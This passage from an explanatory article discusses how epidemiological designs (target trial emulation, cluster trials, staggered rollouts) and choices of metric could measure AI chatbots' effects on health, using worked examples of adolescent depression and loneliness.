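The right analysis depends on whether AI use is a confounder, a mediator or an effect modifier. Researchers normally adjust for a confounder, but if AI use mediates the effect of income on health, adjusting for it could remove part of the effect they want to measure. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little direct evidence that AI acts as a mediator or effect modifier.

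The main worked example is a study of adolescents aged 13–17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. Researchers would track their chatbot use for 12 months with surveys and app logs, and count how many had a depressive episode, defined as a questionnaire score of at least 11 or a clinical diagnosis. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. Nobody has run this study, but it is feasible. If 5% of non-users and 6% of users became depressed in a year, researchers would need about 8,200 adolescents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

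The study would still have some of the problems described above. The chatbots would change during the year, and distressed teenagers may be more likely to seek them out. It would also measure only personal exposure, so a boy who avoids chatbots while all his friends use them would count as unexposed.

Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects with data from AI companies to studying smoking "using only data from cigarette purchasers". This is a fair objection to treating OpenAI's 0.07% as a measure of what ChatGPT does to people. It is less fair to a company's experiments comparing two versions of a chatbot. If a manufacturer randomly gave cigarette buyers one of two kinds of cigarette, the data could show which kind was worse.

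Surveys of the general public include non-users, but Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health. The survey of 1,163 American adults that they analyze didn't link the two either. In that survey, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree.

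Air pollution is an imperfect comparison too, because many people benefit from AI and hardly anyone benefits from breathing soot. A moderate amount of AI use may be better than either none or a lot. Parikh and colleagues accept this and worry that their analogy could make ordinary AI use sound like a disease. Although their analogy is the main alternative to the drug model, they also want registries of AI exposure modeled on drug safety networks.

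### Another "AI epidemiology"

*AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a framework with almost the same name but a different purpose, which is to monitor the advice that AI systems give to professionals such as doctors and loan officers. Software would score each piece of advice for risk, accuracy and agreement with the institution's guidelines, and record whether the expert followed it. For example, if a new recommendation resembled 500 that experts had rejected, the software would warn the next expert.

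Here the "exposures" are the scores, and the outcome is a failed recommendation, meaning one that an expert rejected or that turned out badly. The idea comes from the research that linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular details. Tempest-Walters argues that institutions can likewise learn which AI outputs are unreliable without understanding how the model produced them.

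That could prevent some harm to patients, but the framework isn't designed to measure the effects of AI on people's health. A recommendation that would have worked would count as a failure if the doctor rejected it. A doctor who followed good recommendations for years might gradually lose the ability to manage without them, yet each recommendation would still count as a success. In a later demonstration of the framework, the software scored treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients, so there were no health outcomes to measure.

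### Medicine has seen most of this before

AI is less unusual than a comparison with a pill suggests, because medicine also studies treatments and hazards that are unlike pills. In psychotherapy, every patient has different conversations. Researchers give therapists a manual and record some sessions to check whether they followed it, but still compare everyone assigned to therapy with everyone assigned to something else. People's diets vary in amount and content and change over the years, and nutrition researchers have to rely on questionnaires that people fill in inaccurately. Manufacturers update the flu vaccine regularly, so researchers estimate its effectiveness again each season.

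Vaccines also cause interference, usually beneficial, because vaccinated people are less likely to infect others. A trial in Kolkata, India, published in 2009, randomly assigned 80 neighborhoods to a typhoid vaccine or a different vaccine. Typhoid fell by 61% among people who received the typhoid vaccine and 44% among their unvaccinated neighbors. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within the same neighborhoods would have missed much of the benefit.

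Everyone is exposed to some air pollution, so researchers compare more polluted days or cities with less polluted ones and report how much deaths rise with each increase in pollution. They can estimate how many deaths pollution causes in a city even though they can't identify the people who died from it.

This is a good answer to the objection that AI is too unusual for medical research methods, but a weaker defense of the NNH, which suits pills much better than air pollution. AI also combines difficulties that medical researchers usually face separately. Parikh and colleagues list four: AI creates new content, adapts to each person as they use it, influences health in several ways at once, and changes without users being able to see how. Data on AI are also harder to get than data on air pollution, which governments measure with many of their own monitors.

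### Three designs that can cope

A cluster trial randomly assigns groups, such as schools, instead of individuals. In the invented example, researchers could compare schools where half the students use the companion app with schools where nobody does. They would find that 15% of students are lonely in the schools with the app and 10% in the schools without it. The 5-point difference includes the app's effect on students who don't use it.

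Students at the same school tend to resemble one another, so a cluster trial needs more students than the usual sample size formula gives. Researchers multiply the usual number by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of students surveyed per school and ρ measures how alike students at the same school are. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, the usual formula gives about 680 students per group. With 100 students per school and a ρ of 0.02, this rises to just over 2,000, or about 21 schools per group. That is still fewer than the 5,000 students per group needed to detect the misleading 2-point difference between users and non-users.

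Researchers could not ethically introduce an app that they expected to make students lonely. If students were already using it, researchers could randomly choose schools for a program that helps students use it less. But if the program removed only half of the app's effect, the trial would need more than four times as many schools as it would if the program removed the whole effect.

**Staggered rollouts.** A company that plans to release a feature everywhere can release it in one region after another, in random order. Suppose a chatbot company introduces a safeguard in half its regions. Over the next month, the share of users with signs of a crisis falls from 30 to 24 per 10,000 in those regions, and from 30 to 27 in the regions still waiting. The safeguard's effect is the difference between the two falls, or 3 per 10,000. Without the waiting regions for comparison, the company would have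 attributed the full fall of 6 per 10,000 to the safeguard.

This design is easy to adopt because everybody eventually gets the feature, but that also makes it bad at detecting slow harms. If the rollout takes three months and the harm takes a year to appear, the comparison group will be gone before the harm can be measured. Parikh and colleagues suggest also using changes that nobody randomized, such as a new law or a change in a platform's safety filters. These are riskier to interpret because governments and companies often act after a bad month, and the next month might have been better without the change.

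**Target trial emulation.** When a randomized trial is impossible, researchers can write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join, when follow-up would start and what they would compare. They then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records. The main advantage is a clear starting date, so that people who later quit are still counted. Suppose 1,000 teenagers start using a companion app. Within three months, 80 become depressed and delete it, and another 20 become depressed later but keep using it. A survey of current users at the end of the year would find 20 depressed teenagers among 920, or about 2%. If 5% of similar non-users became depressed, the app would seem to protect people. Following all 1,000 from the day they started would find 100 depressed, or 10%, showing that the app had doubled the risk.

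An emulation would count all 1,000 from the day they started and compare them with similar teenagers who didn't start at that time. Epidemiologists did something similar in 2008 with hormone therapy for menopause. An observational study had suggested that the therapy protected women from heart disease, while a large randomized trial had not. When the epidemiologists analyzed the observational data like a trial, much of the disagreement disappeared.

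Parikh and colleagues recommend target trial emulation but don't carry one out. Their adolescent study already specifies who could join, what to measure and which confounders to adjust for. To turn it into an emulation, researchers would need to define the starting date and the patterns of use to compare. Confounders that nobody recorded could still bias the results.

### Matching the metric to the harm

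The right metric depends mainly on how quickly the harm appears and whether it happens to identifiable people:

| Type of harm | Examples | Metrics that suit it | Best sources of evidence | Main thing to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute and individual | A suicide attempt, or a hospital admission with delusions | Case reports, and cases per 100,000 users. Absolute risk difference and NNH if there is a comparison group | Reports with transcripts, large company trials, staggered rollouts | Treating a count of reports as a risk |
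| Slow and individual | Loneliness, dependency, lost skills | Average change, and absolute risk difference at a cut-off chosen in advance, for a stated dose and model version | Trials lasting months, long-term studies of users and non-users, target trial emulation | Relying on adverse-event reports, which will miss most cases |
| Spread across society | Shifts in opinion, worse medical information, effects on non-users | Average shift in a whole population, error rates in samples of information, and population impact numbers where cases are countable | Cluster trials, staggered rollouts, regular public surveys | Publishing an NNH based on users and non-users who affect each other |
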